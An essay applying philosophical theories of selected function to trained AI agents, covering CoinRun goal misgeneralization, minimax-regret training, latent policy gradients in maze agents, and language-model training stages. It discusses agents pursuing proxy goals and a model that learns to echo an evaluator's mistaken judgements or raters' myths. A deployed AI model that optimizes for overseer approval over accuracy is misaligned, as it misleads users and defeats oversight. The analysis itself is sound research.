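The same test works for CoinRun. An agent that reaches the end of the level earns nothing if we remove the coin and keep the wall, but earns 10 if we remove the wall and keep the coin. So touching the coin caused the reward, and being near the wall only correlated with it. This is the best argument that training selected for getting coins. It does not depend on what the designers wanted, because if the game had mistakenly rewarded touching the wall, the same test would show that touching the wall caused the reward.

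The gap account can still apply if training preserved a habit of running right. On Sober's definition, a trait is an adaptation for some result if there was selection for the trait because it caused that result. Training could have selected for running right because it caused the agent to get coins. The function of the habit would then be getting coins, and an agent that kept running right but no longer got coins would have the gap that the account describes.

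### What the agent responds to

The best argument that training selected the proxy starts from what the agent can detect rather than from what was rewarded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander argues that a frog's visual system cannot have the function of responding to food as such. The system responds to things that are small, dark and moving, whether or not they are nutritious, and natural selection cannot have selected it for a sensitivity it never had.

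Experiments by Trinh and Nguyen and by Shah and colleagues suggest that the CoinRun agent may never have been very sensitive to coins. If no version of the network ever steered by the coin, training could only have preserved steering by other things, such as the direction of the end of the level.

This argument is convincing about the function of the agent's vision but leaves open the function of its running. A frog's eyes may have the function of detecting small dark things while its snapping has the function of getting food. The gap account needs only a claim about the function of behavior, like the one about snapping. It should describe the CoinRun agent as failing to get coins rather than failing to detect them, because detecting them may never have been one of its functions.

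Another argument that training selected the proxy is based on the critic, whose estimates of future reward PPO uses to judge the agent's moves. The critic that Langosco and colleagues examined assigned high value to the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. So at least late in training, PPO may have strengthened running right because it brought the agent closer to the end, and the coin may have made no difference to those updates.

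But the critic learned those estimates from rewards, and only coins produced rewards. If the coins had disappeared during training, the agent would have kept reaching the end but earned less than the critic predicted, and the algorithm would have lowered the estimates. Getting near the end strengthened the moves that led there only because coins had made it a good predictor of reward. The coin therefore still explains why the habit lasted, but indirectly, through the critic's estimates.

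### More than one true description

The training history may not favour either answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an imaginary population of antelopes in which a new form of haemoglobin spread. This haemoglobin took up more oxygen, which let the antelopes move to higher ground, where they found richer summer pasture, became healthier and had more offspring. Each of these effects helped the new form to spread, so it is hard to say which is its function.

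Goode and Griffiths (1995), in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, argue that philosophers who use the distinction to choose between descriptions of a function often treat complementary descriptions as rivals. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* argues that Goode and Griffiths misuse Sober's analysis too. Whoever is right about Sober, the distinction works best for excluding side effects, such as the heart's noise, and is less useful for choosing between two steps that both led to the same success.

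Reaching the end of a CoinRun level was a step toward reward, since it brought the agent to the coin. Touching the wall was not, because the level ended once the agent touched the coin. So the best argument that the training history doesn't settle which goal was selected is that "reach the end" and "get the coin" both correctly describe what training selected for. When the coin is moved, the agent still reaches the end but fails to get the coin.

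This answer would weaken the gap account without refuting it, since an agent that fails at one of its two functions still has a gap. A defender can also point out that training preserved reaching the end because it led to the coin, not the other way around. Getting the coin therefore seems the better candidate for the selected function in CoinRun.

In other cases, it is less clear which goal training selected. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether pieces of code are correct. Later the agent meets code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. It may give the correct label or the label the engineer would have given. Both policies were optimal in training because all the engineer's labels there were correct.

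If the engineer's verdict changed but the code did not, the reward would change with the verdict. This suggests that training selected for agreeing with the engineer. But the engineer's verdicts in training depended on whether the code was correct, so correctness, unlike the wall in CoinRun, was an earlier cause of the reward. Nothing else in the training history seems able to settle which goal was selected. If the agent's function is to agree with the engineer, then an agent that repeats the engineer's mistakes is performing its function. The paper treats this as a form of misgeneralization, so a defender of the gap account would have to reject that classification or appeal to the designers' intentions.

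### Levels that separate the goals

The paper also formally defines when two goals are hard to tell apart. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if, under every training distribution, the same policies are optimal for both. The two objectives diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U.

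*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* classifies individual levels instead. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible average return under the intended goal, where return is total discounted reward. For a mouse in a maze, the intended goal might be to reach the cheese and the proxy goal to reach the top left corner. A level with the cheese in that corner is then non-distinguishing, while most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

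Both definitions concern which policies do best, not what causes the reward. In an ambiguous environment, the same policies would do best whichever of the two goals the reward depended on. Similarly, a toy that sorted marbles by colour would let through the same red, round marbles as one that sorted them by shape. Ambiguity explains why training may fail to produce the intended behaviour, but it does not show that training failed to select for the intended goal.

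Adding even a few levels that distinguish the intended goal from its proxy usually ends the ambiguity, because the best policy must now do well in those levels too. But training rarely finds the best policy. The paper's first theorem shows how a policy that ignores the intended goal can survive training.

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other 99%. It can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the optimum, it can stop at this one. Now suppose that 90% of later levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each. Its average loss is then more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

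In general, let α and β again be the shares of distinguishing levels in training and later, and let ε be the shortfall allowed in training. If α ≤ ε, some policy falls at most ε short of the optimum in training but more than βC short of it later. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will produce it.

### Training on the worst levels

The paper's remedy is to stop averaging over a fixed mix of levels. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return minus the return the policy actually earns:

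G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary chooses the mix of levels that gives the policy the highest average regret, and training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest under this worst mix. In the example above, the adversary could choose only distinguishing levels. The proxy policy's average regret would rise from at most 0.01 to more than 0.8, and training would no longer accept it.

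According to the second theorem, a policy within ε of the optimum by this standard is also within ε of the best possible return under any later mix of the same levels. A policy that plays every level perfectly has no regret under any mix, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The adversary could have chosen the later mix, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε. With ε at 0.02, the later loss is at most 0.02, compared with more than 0.72 for the proxy policy.

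The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level and that the adversary can find the worst mix of levels. The remedy also needs a reward that remains reliable on levels where the two goals call for different behavior. CoinRun has such a reward, but a human evaluator who cannot spot a fault in code does not provide one. Regret is a better guide for the adversary than low reward, because an adversary looking for low reward could keep choosing levels that offer little reward to any policy and do not separate the two goals.

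The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. In another, it was usually on a dish, which was the proxy. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested each policy on 256 distinguishing levels.

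Ordinary training, which drew levels at random from the fixed mix, misgeneralized in the corner and keys-and-chests games until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. The regret-based methods stored levels on which the policy seemed to have high regret and trained it on those. In the corner game, all of them worked with 1% distinguishing levels, and some with fewer. The most advanced version also made small random changes to stored levels and used a solver to calculate the best possible return. It was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including one in 100,000.

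The solver made a large difference because, without it, the algorithm had to estimate the best possible return in a level from the highest return it had seen there. In keys and chests, high returns were unlikely to happen by chance when there were few chests, so the algorithm underestimated the regret in the levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. The method that edited levels then did worse than ordinary training. When there were no distinguishing levels at all, the adversary had none to find, but the method could still prevent misgeneralization if the researchers allowed edits that created them.

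### CoinRun with some coins moved

Langosco and colleagues had already trained a series of agents in CoinRun itself, each with a different share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They measured how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and went to the end of the level. They counted deaths and getting stuck separately, so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for pursuit of the wrong goal.

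An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so the researchers used the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident as a baseline. The agent trained only with coins at the end of the level did slightly better than this baseline. Agents trained with randomly placed coins in 2% of levels did much better, and raising that percentage improved results further.

The researchers did not test any share between 0% and 2%, so this experiment doesn't show where CoinRun agents begin to change. The threshold clearly differs between tasks, since ordinary training in the corner game needed a share of distinguishing levels about five times as large as the smallest share that worked so well in CoinRun. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept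 using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the cheese had long since stopped always being in the exact corner.

### When rare levels leave the policy unchanged

In the corner game, ordinary training still produced policies that headed for the corner when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The gap account is strongest here because those levels show that the cheese caused the reward. For the original CoinRun agent, we have to imagine moving the coin during training to show the same thing about the coin. In the 1% of levels, the mouse could reach an empty corner and earn nothing, or find the cheese and earn the reward. Reaching the corner therefore cannot by itself explain why training preserved the habit of going there. The habit lasted because it led to cheese in the other 99% of levels, so its function is to get cheese.

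Real frogs are probably in a similar position. Fodor's perfect match between flies and small dark things is unrealistic, and ancestral frogs presumably snapped at some things that did not feed them. Those snaps did not help the habit survive, which is a good reason to say that snapping is for getting food.

The policy's function does not depend on the rare levels, which failed to change the policy. A selected function has to explain why a feature persisted, and the habit of going to the corner would have persisted without those levels. The cheese in the ordinary levels explains the habit, because it already caused the reward there. The rare levels are only evidence of this cause. If this is right, the original CoinRun agent also has the function of getting coins, although its training contained no such evidence and we have to rely on the reward rule to identify the cause.

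The rare levels do add to the argument about sensitivity, because they create some selection for steering by the cheese. A slight tendency to steer by the cheese earns no extra reward when the cheese is always in the corner, but it can earn more once some levels place the cheese elsewhere. Selection for a trait does not guarantee that the trait will spread, though, and Sober notes that correlations with other traits affect whether it does. In the corner game, the selection was apparently too weak. The policy had a habit whose function was to get cheese, but it did not reliably steer by the cheese.

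A policy like this already failed in 1% of its training levels, so it resembles the hoverfly with a blind spot and is not a clear case of mismatch. It also falls outside the definition of goal misgeneralization in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which requires the agent to be optimal under every training distribution. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* requires only that the policy be close to optimal in training. This standard seems more useful because real training usually stops short of the optimum.

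## Whether a function predicts behaviour in new situations

Knowing what training selected for does not guarantee that we know what a system will do. A policy whose function is to get cheese may still run to an empty corner. The CoinRun agent often ran past misplaced coins, so the obvious way to predict from a function, which is to expect a thing to do what it is for, would often have failed.

### Functions and behaviour come apart

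Systems with the same selected function can behave differently off distribution. All the CoinRun agents earned their reward from coins, so on the gap account they all have the function of getting coins. But the agents trained with a few coins moved were much better at reaching misplaced coins than the original agent.

Agents that receive identical feedback in training can still behave differently later. In the code-checking example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an agent that judges the code and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict receive the same feedback throughout training. They behave differently only when the code has a fault that the engineer would miss.

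Systems with different functions can also behave alike. The perfect imitator of the CoinRun agent was trained by supervised learning to copy the agent's moves. Training preserved the imitator's weights because they reproduced the recorded moves, so on Butlin's account their function is to reproduce those moves. When both networks run past a misplaced coin, the original agent is failing at its function, while the imitator is performing its own.

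Butlin can accept this result because he wants to explain what systems do, and the two learning processes provide different explanations. But if the forecast is the same for both processes, the difference in explanation doesn't help someone who wants to predict behaviour.

A real copy would probably be imperfect. If someone built it from recordings of the original in only the training levels, it might match the original there but behave differently once the coin had moved. To be sure of a match in the new levels, they would have to record the original there too, and those recordings would already show the behaviour they wanted to predict.

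The most extreme duplicate is an accidental double of a person, which has no relevant history and so has a heart with no function. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson's version of this case. Lightning in a swamp destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica, Swampman, who moves into his house without anyone noticing the difference.

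The same thing could happen to a network. Training starts from random parameters, and there is a minute chance that these would exactly match those of the finished CoinRun agent. The untrained network would then play just as the agent does, without having any selected function. A network's behaviour depends on its current parameters, the situation it is in, and any random numbers it uses to pick its moves. Once we know these, learning its function cannot improve our prediction.

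### What a history adds to a sample of behaviour

That argument is sound, but it assumes we can use a complete description of the system. The CoinRun agent's parameters are all stored in a file, yet nobody can tell just by reading them what the agent will do in an unfamiliar level. So we still need to ask whether knowing a function helps people whose knowledge of the system is incomplete.

Millikan argues that no science could predict Swampman's properties directly from those of human beings. She defines a real kind as a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that we can learn about most of them by studying a few. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs copy their genes from earlier frogs and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Swampman and Davidson are alike for a different reason, because they have the same inner structure. We can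 infer that Swampman has a salivation reflex, but only because Davidson has one.

Networks that go through the same training seem to form a rough kind of this sort. If five CoinRun agents have run past misplaced coins, we have some reason to expect the same of a sixth that trained on the same levels, even if we have never seen it play. We would have no such reason for a random network unless we knew it was a duplicate of one we had seen. The justification for the inference about the sixth agent is the shared training, which is more specific than a shared function. Agents that trained with some coins moved have the same function as these six, but the inference would be wrong about them.

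Knowing a system's history also helps us extrapolate from what it has already done. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan imagines seeing a small part of a sheet of paper, with marks that look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. Whether the rest of the sheet will look like the rest of Stockholm depends on how the marks got there. It probably will if somebody was drawing a map, but almost certainly won't if somebody spilled ink. Similarly, if an untrained network happened to cross a CoinRun level, we shouldn't expect it to cross the next one. We can reasonably expect this of a trained agent, because training explains its first success and makes a second likely.

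Millikan directs this argument at Dennett, whose intentional stance is a way of predicting behaviour from patterns in current behaviour. She thinks anyone who makes such predictions implicitly assumes that selection, or something selection produced, designed the system to behave that way. This is a good point against anyone who thinks behaviour alone tells us what to expect. But it gives much more support to the prediction that the CoinRun agent will keep crossing levels than to the prediction that it will get the coin. Both predictions would be reasonable extrapolations from the training levels, but only the first turned out to be true.

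### Predicting that a thing will do its job

Sometimes a function is enough to make a prediction. If you know that the object on the ceiling is a smoke alarm, you can confidently predict that it will sound when there is smoke, without knowing what is inside it. But Millikan observes that it would be risky to predict that a chess computer will win just because its makers designed it to. You would need to know something about how it was supposed to win. The CoinRun agent resembles the smoke alarm in its original levels. To predict what it will do when the coin is moved, you need to know how it finds coins, a method no one designed.

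Functions also differ from laws in that they may fail often. Millikan notes that predators typically miss their prey many times for every catch, and that the average little fish gets eaten by a bigger one. Behaviour is especially likely to fail because it usually has to work through the environment, which animals find much harder to keep stable than their own insides.

This suggests a more careful way to predict from a function. A function should predict behaviour well as long as Normal conditions hold, meaning the circumstances that explain how the feature succeeded in the past. When some of them change, we can ask which parts of the job depended on them. For the CoinRun agent, the parts are clearing obstacles, crossing the level and getting the coin. Consider three possible changes:

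- The levels have new layouts of the usual kind. Every condition still holds, so the agent should get the coin.
- The coin moves. The conditions for clearing obstacles still hold, so the agent should cross the level as skilfully as before, but it may miss the coin.
- The enemies move twice as fast. Now the agent may not get across at all.

In the second case, this reasoning comes close to predicting goal misgeneralization and distinguishes it from the incompetence in the third case. This is the best defence of the claim that functions have predictive value. Knowing a function lets us say what success would be and look for changes that could prevent it.

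It is hard to decide what the Normal conditions are. Suppose a second agent, trained on the same levels, steers by the sight of the coin. It too has only met coins at the end of a level, but an explanation of how it got them need not mention this, because its method would have worked wherever the coins were. The coin's position is therefore a Normal condition only for the first agent. To tell which agent we have, we need to know how it finds coins, which is almost what we were trying to predict.

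A cautious developer could treat every regularity in the training levels as a possible Normal condition and test the agent with each one changed. This is sensible, but there may be thousands of regularities to test. Knowing the function shortens the list a little, because the developer can start with the regularities that connected the agent's behaviour to its reward.

Even a correct list would leave out what the agent will do when it fails. An agent that misses the coin might run to the far wall, wander about or stand still. If it competently pursues another goal, a developer would want to know what that goal is.

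### Choices between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young try to predict what agents will pursue outside the training distribution from how they were trained. Their agents move around a maze on an 8 by 8 grid, looking for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other move carries a penalty of 0.1. Each episode has a new maze and lasts at most 200 moves. Each agent was a convolutional neural network, a type well suited to images, with 4.8 million parameters. The agents were trained with PPO, the same algorithm used for the CoinRun agent.

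Some agents trained for a single stage of 3 million steps, with one goal object. Others trained for a second stage of the same length, usually with a different goal. Some stages also included a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward. Brown and Young call the sequence of stages a training pipeline. They report 190 distinct pipelines and 298 agents.

For the tests, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze. For example, an agent that had been rewarded only for reaching red crosses might face a blue cross and a red ring. They used 24 kinds of object, some of which had a colour or one of two shapes that had never belonged to a goal. This made 276 pairs, each with its own test environment. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair, and they recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

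The agents could have chosen erratically, since nothing in training required any consistency between one pair and another. To find out, Brown and Young used a method that chess organisations use to rate players. For each agent, they gave every object a score, such that the probability of choosing object A over object B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores calculated from three quarters of an agent's test pairs were tested on the remaining quarter. Excluding near ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of cases.

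This figure measures how coherent the agents' choices were, not how well training history predicts them. Brown and Young obtained the scores by watching each agent in the new situations. If we have seen an agent prefer crosses to rings and rings to diamonds, we can guess that it will prefer crosses to diamonds, whatever its history. The result supports the behavioural view of goals because it shows that these agents had fairly stable preferences off distribution, but it does not show whether those preferences could have been predicted before anyone had seen them.

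### Latent policy gradients

For that task, Brown and Young replace the real network with a much simpler imaginary learner and simulate its training. They call the method latent policy gradients. The imaginary learner has just ten adjustable numbers, the latent variables w, because the objects have ten features between them (four colours and six shapes). An object is a list φ of ten entries, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The learner assigns the object a value

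v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. S determines how quickly the learner comes to value each feature, and how far training on one feature changes the value of others. When there is only one object in the maze, the learner reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v). With two objects, the chances of reaching the first, the second or neither are in the ratio e^v₁ : e^v₂ : 1.

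The simulation takes the learner through the same stages as the real agent. In each stage, it changes w in small steps, always in the direction that most improves the learner's chance of reaching the goal. A further term in the calculation favours some randomness, so the improvement stops when the goal's value reaches a target, T. If there is no distractor and the stage lasts long enough, the result is

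w = w₀ + [(T − φ · Sw₀) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

Here φ describes the goal and w₀ is the value of w at the start of the stage. T − φ · Sw₀ is the shortfall between the goal's present value and its target. Learning moves w in the direction Sᵀφ, and dividing by the squared length of Sᵀφ makes the step exactly long enough to remove the shortfall. All the settings of w that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, and training moves w to the nearest point on that surface, which is called a projection. A second stage starts where the first ended and projects w onto the surface for the new goal.

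An example with invented numbers makes this easier to follow. Suppose that shape has a saliency of 2 and colour a saliency of 1, that training on one feature has no effect on others, that all values start at zero and that the target is 5. An agent trains on a red cross:

1. The direction of learning is 1 for red and 2 for cross. Its squared length is 1² + 2² = 5.
2. The shortfall is 5 − 0 = 5, so the step is 5/5 = 1 times that direction. The latent variables become 1 for red and 2 for cross.
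3. Multiplying by the saliencies again, red adds 1 × 1 = 1 to an object's value and cross adds 2 × 2 = 4.

The red cross now has a value of 5, as intended. A blue cross has a value of 4 and a red ring a value of 1. If the agent has to choose between the blue cross and the red ring, it favours the cross by e^(4 − 1), or about 20 to 1.

This agent's selected function is to reach red crosses. Neither object is a red cross, so the function doesn't predict which one the agent will choose. If we swap the saliencies, so that colour has a saliency of 2 and shape has 1, the agent now favours the red ring by about 20 to 1, although its training and function are the same. With equal saliencies, the odds would be even.

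Brown and Young's agents typically did not pursue most objects, so it would have been reasonable to predict from the function that the agent would ignore both objects here. But the agents tended to pursue objects that shared certain features with their goal, and those features varied with the goal. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Someone who knew only that each agent was for reaching a particular red shape could not have anticipated this difference.

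### How well the method predicts

In the real model, Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers (the saliencies, the target and the starting point) to the agents' observed choices, and used the same 57 for every agent. The predictions therefore differ between agents only because the descriptions of their training differ.

They compared the method with several alternatives, including a memoryless model, which uses only the last stage of training, and an order-blind model, which uses both stages but ignores their order. The table gives each model's average loss, which measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better.

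| Model | Tested on pipelines left out of the fitting | Fitted to one-stage pipelines, tested on two-stage ones |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Order-blind | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Memoryless | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for all outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The agents were not perfectly coherent, so even the best fixed values for each agent and object would leave a loss of about 0.092. When Brown and Young fitted the method to all the data, its loss was 0.151, which closed almost four fifths of the gap between random guessing and that limit. The memoryless model closed about three fifths of the gap.

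In 87.71% of cases, again leaving out near ties, the method correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. When Brown and Young excluded attempts that reached neither object, to isolate the agents' relative preferences, accuracy was 79.03%. This is probably the better figure to compare with the 89.73% for coherence. Both accuracy figures come from a model fitted to all the data, including the choices it was predicting. This probably inflates them only slightly, since the loss was barely higher for pipelines left out of the fitting.

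The second column of the table is perhaps more impressive, because a model fitted only to agents with one stage of training still made useful predictions about agents with two. When Brown and Young fitted the model without any distractors, it also predicted the choices of agents that had trained with distractors.

### Values from the first stage

The memoryless model does worse because the first stage of training still affects the agent after the second. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, favoured blue objects and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on the red cross. Across the two-stage pipelines, features that had belonged only to the first goal scored much higher than in similar pipelines that had never included them.

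The invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent that trained on a red cross now trains on a blue ring. The blue ring starts with a value of 0, so learning adds 1 for blue and 2 for ring and leaves the numbers for red and cross unchanged. Afterwards, the blue ring and the red cross both have a value of 5, so the agent is equally likely to choose either. A memoryless model would give the red cross a value of 0 and predict that the agent favours the blue ring by about 148 to 1. The old preference survives here because the second stage contains no red crosses, so the agent never loses reward by pursuing them.

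Now suppose the second goal is a red ring, which is the same colour as the first. It already has a value of 1 because it is red, so the shortfall is only 4. Learning adds 0.8 for red and 1.6 for ring, leaving red at 1.8, cross at 2 and ring at 1.6. The agent values red more than before, and rings less than if it had trained on the red ring alone. If the two stages had come in the opposite order, cross would have ended at 1.6 and ring at 2. Faced with a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent would favour whichever shape it learned first, by about 2 to 1.

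Brown and Young found similar effects in the real agents. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less, and red more, than an agent trained only on the red cross. They compare their method to a theory of animal learning that predicts blocking, in which an animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a sound later added to the light. Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's preferences considerably when the two goals shared a feature, but not when they did not. This may be why the model that ignores order does almost as well overall.

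Which stage fixes such an agent's function is a separate question. But if we said its function was only to reach its latest goal, we would have no reason to expect it to be drawn to blue diamonds too.

### Limits of the maze experiments

Brown and Young used one network architecture and one learning algorithm, in one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. The agents' preference for shape over colour reflects a known tendency of convolutional networks, so the fitted saliencies may not apply to other systems. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This assumption suits coloured shapes but may not suit goals such as being honest, which do not divide neatly into parts.

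Each agent trained with only one random seed, the number that determines its starting parameters and the random events in its training, so the experiments do not directly show how much two agents with the same history would differ by chance. Brown and Young point out that the many similar pipelines partly make up for this, since a chance result in one agent is unlikely to recur across dozens of others.

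A more basic limit is that they found the saliencies by observing how agents behaved off distribution. The method can predict a new agent's choices without testing that agent, but only if someone has already tested others like it. Millikan's real kinds allow this sort of inference, from some members of a group to the rest. The method would be of little use for the first system of a new type.

### The function, the history and the learner

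Someone who thinks functions are predictive could cite these results as support. To predict an agent's choices, Brown and Young need to know its goal in each stage, and an etiologist would cite the same goals in stating its function. In the example, we know from "reach red crosses" that φ has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross. The function therefore contributes to the prediction, but the prediction also requires the saliencies, which are properties of the learner, and sometimes facts about training that make no difference to the function.

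Distractors are a good example of such facts. Suppose two agents train to reach red crosses, with the same invented saliencies as before, but the second agent's mazes also contain a blue cross that earns nothing. Both agents have the function of reaching red crosses. At the start of training, the second agent is equally likely to reach the goal, the distractor or neither. According to Brown and Young's equations, the first step of learning then moves w in proportion to two thirds of the goal's direction minus one third of the distractor's:

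- red: ⅔ × 1 = ⅔
- cross: ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 2 = ⅔
- blue: −⅓ × 1 = −⅓

When we multiply by the saliencies, the value of a blue cross rises by 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 and the value of a red ring rises by ⅔, so the blue cross gains 1.5 times as much value as the red ring. Without the distractor, it would gain 4 times as much as the red ring. The two agents' preferences therefore start to diverge from the first step, and we can predict this from their histories but not from the function they share.

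An etiologist could answer by describing the functions in more detail. Perhaps the second agent also has a mechanism whose function is to tell red crosses from blue ones, because agents that could do so earned more reward. This is plausible, and such detailed functions would support better predictions. But to know that training had produced this mechanism, we would need to know what else was in the mazes and what the network could learn from it. We would then be inferring the detailed function from the same evidence that lets us predict the behaviour directly.

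No one has worked out saliencies for CoinRun, where the relevant features would include the coin, the wall and the direction of travel. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), discusses whether we could have predicted what the CoinRun agent would pursue. It suggests that training tends to produce the simplest goal that succeeds, because a simple goal requires fewer of the network's parameters to have particular values. In a space with three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of possible solutions, whereas fixing two leaves only a line, and a search is more likely to run into the surface. The post cites a simulated world in which an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent first learns to chop trees regardless of how many are left, and only later learns to hold back when there are few.

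The post offers this as a guess and reports no experiments of its own. It compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", and the first is simpler. But "get the coin" is just as short, so the number of words in a goal can't be what matters. A commenter on the post suspects that the order in which a network learns things matters more than how many parameters they take up. Brown and Young's results fit this fairly well. "Reach crosses" and "reach red things" seem about equally simple, yet the agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses. Brown and Young also interpret part of their saliency matrix as a set of learning rates for different features.

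The argument from duplicates also applies to predictions of this kind. A network that came by chance to have the same parameters as one of the maze agents would make the same choices, but someone predicting from training history would treat it as untrained and get those choices wrong. Training history predicts behaviour only because it normally shapes the system's present make-up, and how it does so depends on the learner. The CoinRun agent's function is to get coins, so we know what would count as success and have a reason to worry when the coin moves. To predict that the agent will carry on to the end of the level, we would also need to know what its training levels contained, and that a network of this kind learns to run right more readily than it learns to look for coins.

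## Which stage of training fixes a language model's function

Brown and Young's maze agents trained for at most two stages, each of which rewarded reaching an object. The stages of training a chatbot differ much more. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the usual sequence in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In pre-training, a network learns from an enormous collection of text and code to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. This produces a base model, which continues texts plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on more selective material. They usually start with example prompts and responses, then use people's rankings of different responses to make the model more helpful, honest and harmless.

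Suppose a chatbot repeats a popular myth when someone asks about it. If its function is to predict text, it may have succeeded, because plenty of text repeats the myth. If its function is to produce answers that people rank highly, its success depends on whether those people believe the myth. If its function is to give accurate answers, it has failed. We can't use the gap account to tell whether the chatbot's behaviour departs from its function until we know which of these effects training selected for.

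### What prediction and fine-tuning select for

Butlin holds that pre-training can give functions to a model's features but cannot give the model goals. As with AlexNet, the model's outputs during training do not affect its later inputs, so it cannot learn to choose one word in order to set up a better one later. In use, the model receives its own words as input, which makes it look more like an agent, but pre-training never rewarded it for exploiting this.

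Reinforcement learning on complete answers appears to meet Butlin's condition for having a goal, because the model's early words limit what it can say next and the reward depends on the whole answer. Fine-tuning on example responses does not, because the model is still predicting text someone else supplied. On this view, a chatbot might get functions from every training stage but goals only from reinforcement learning.

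Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model only ever predicts the next word. This inference ignores fine-tuning, which optimizes models for other functions, and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Etiologists can accept the second point, because they never claimed that a thing's function describes everything it does. Features of a base model may also have more specific functions than predicting text. If the model learned to add because some of its training text contained sums, the features that do the adding have the function of getting sums right and thereby improving the predictions.

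Tasks hidden in the text in this way play a part in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who call them latent tasks. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world and not just about words. They think this requires two things:

1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
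2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information.

Language models can meet the first condition because the people who wrote their training text were in contact with the world. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on other people's testimony.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. An answer's accuracy depends on the state of the world, so fine-tuning for accuracy preserves internal states that track the world. They are more tentative about whether pre-training alone can meet the condition, and find this most plausible in restricted domains such as board games. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello. Researchers could work out from its internal activity whether each square was black, white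 or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Tracking the board helps to predict legal moves, so training may well have selected for it.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 workshop paper, starts from the same kind of theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that a pre-trained model's internal states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of the model's outputs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly objects that a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters.

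This disagreement resembles the problem of the engineer who labels code. If the raters believe a myth, a model that repeats it gets more reward than one that states the facts. This supports the workshop paper's conclusion for training that relies on human rankings. The conclusion is less convincing when a program checks the answers, for example by running the model's code. People still have to write the tests, but nobody's opinion of a particular answer affects the reward.

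A model's features may get their functions from different stages of training, so we have to ask about each feature separately. The features that keep track of an Othello board, or of grammar, could get their functions from pre-training, while a habit of admitting uncertainty could get its function from fine-tuning.

### Functions that lapse

A feature can outlast the stage that selected it, and on a simple historical view it keeps its function for as long as it lasts. In *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994), Peter Godfrey-Smith defended a stricter view, that a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has maintained it in the recent past. Some cave fish, for example, still have the remains of eyes. Selection favoured those eyes for seeing when the fish's ancestors lived in the light, but it stopped maintaining them for that purpose long ago, so on Godfrey-Smith's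 view seeing is no longer their function.

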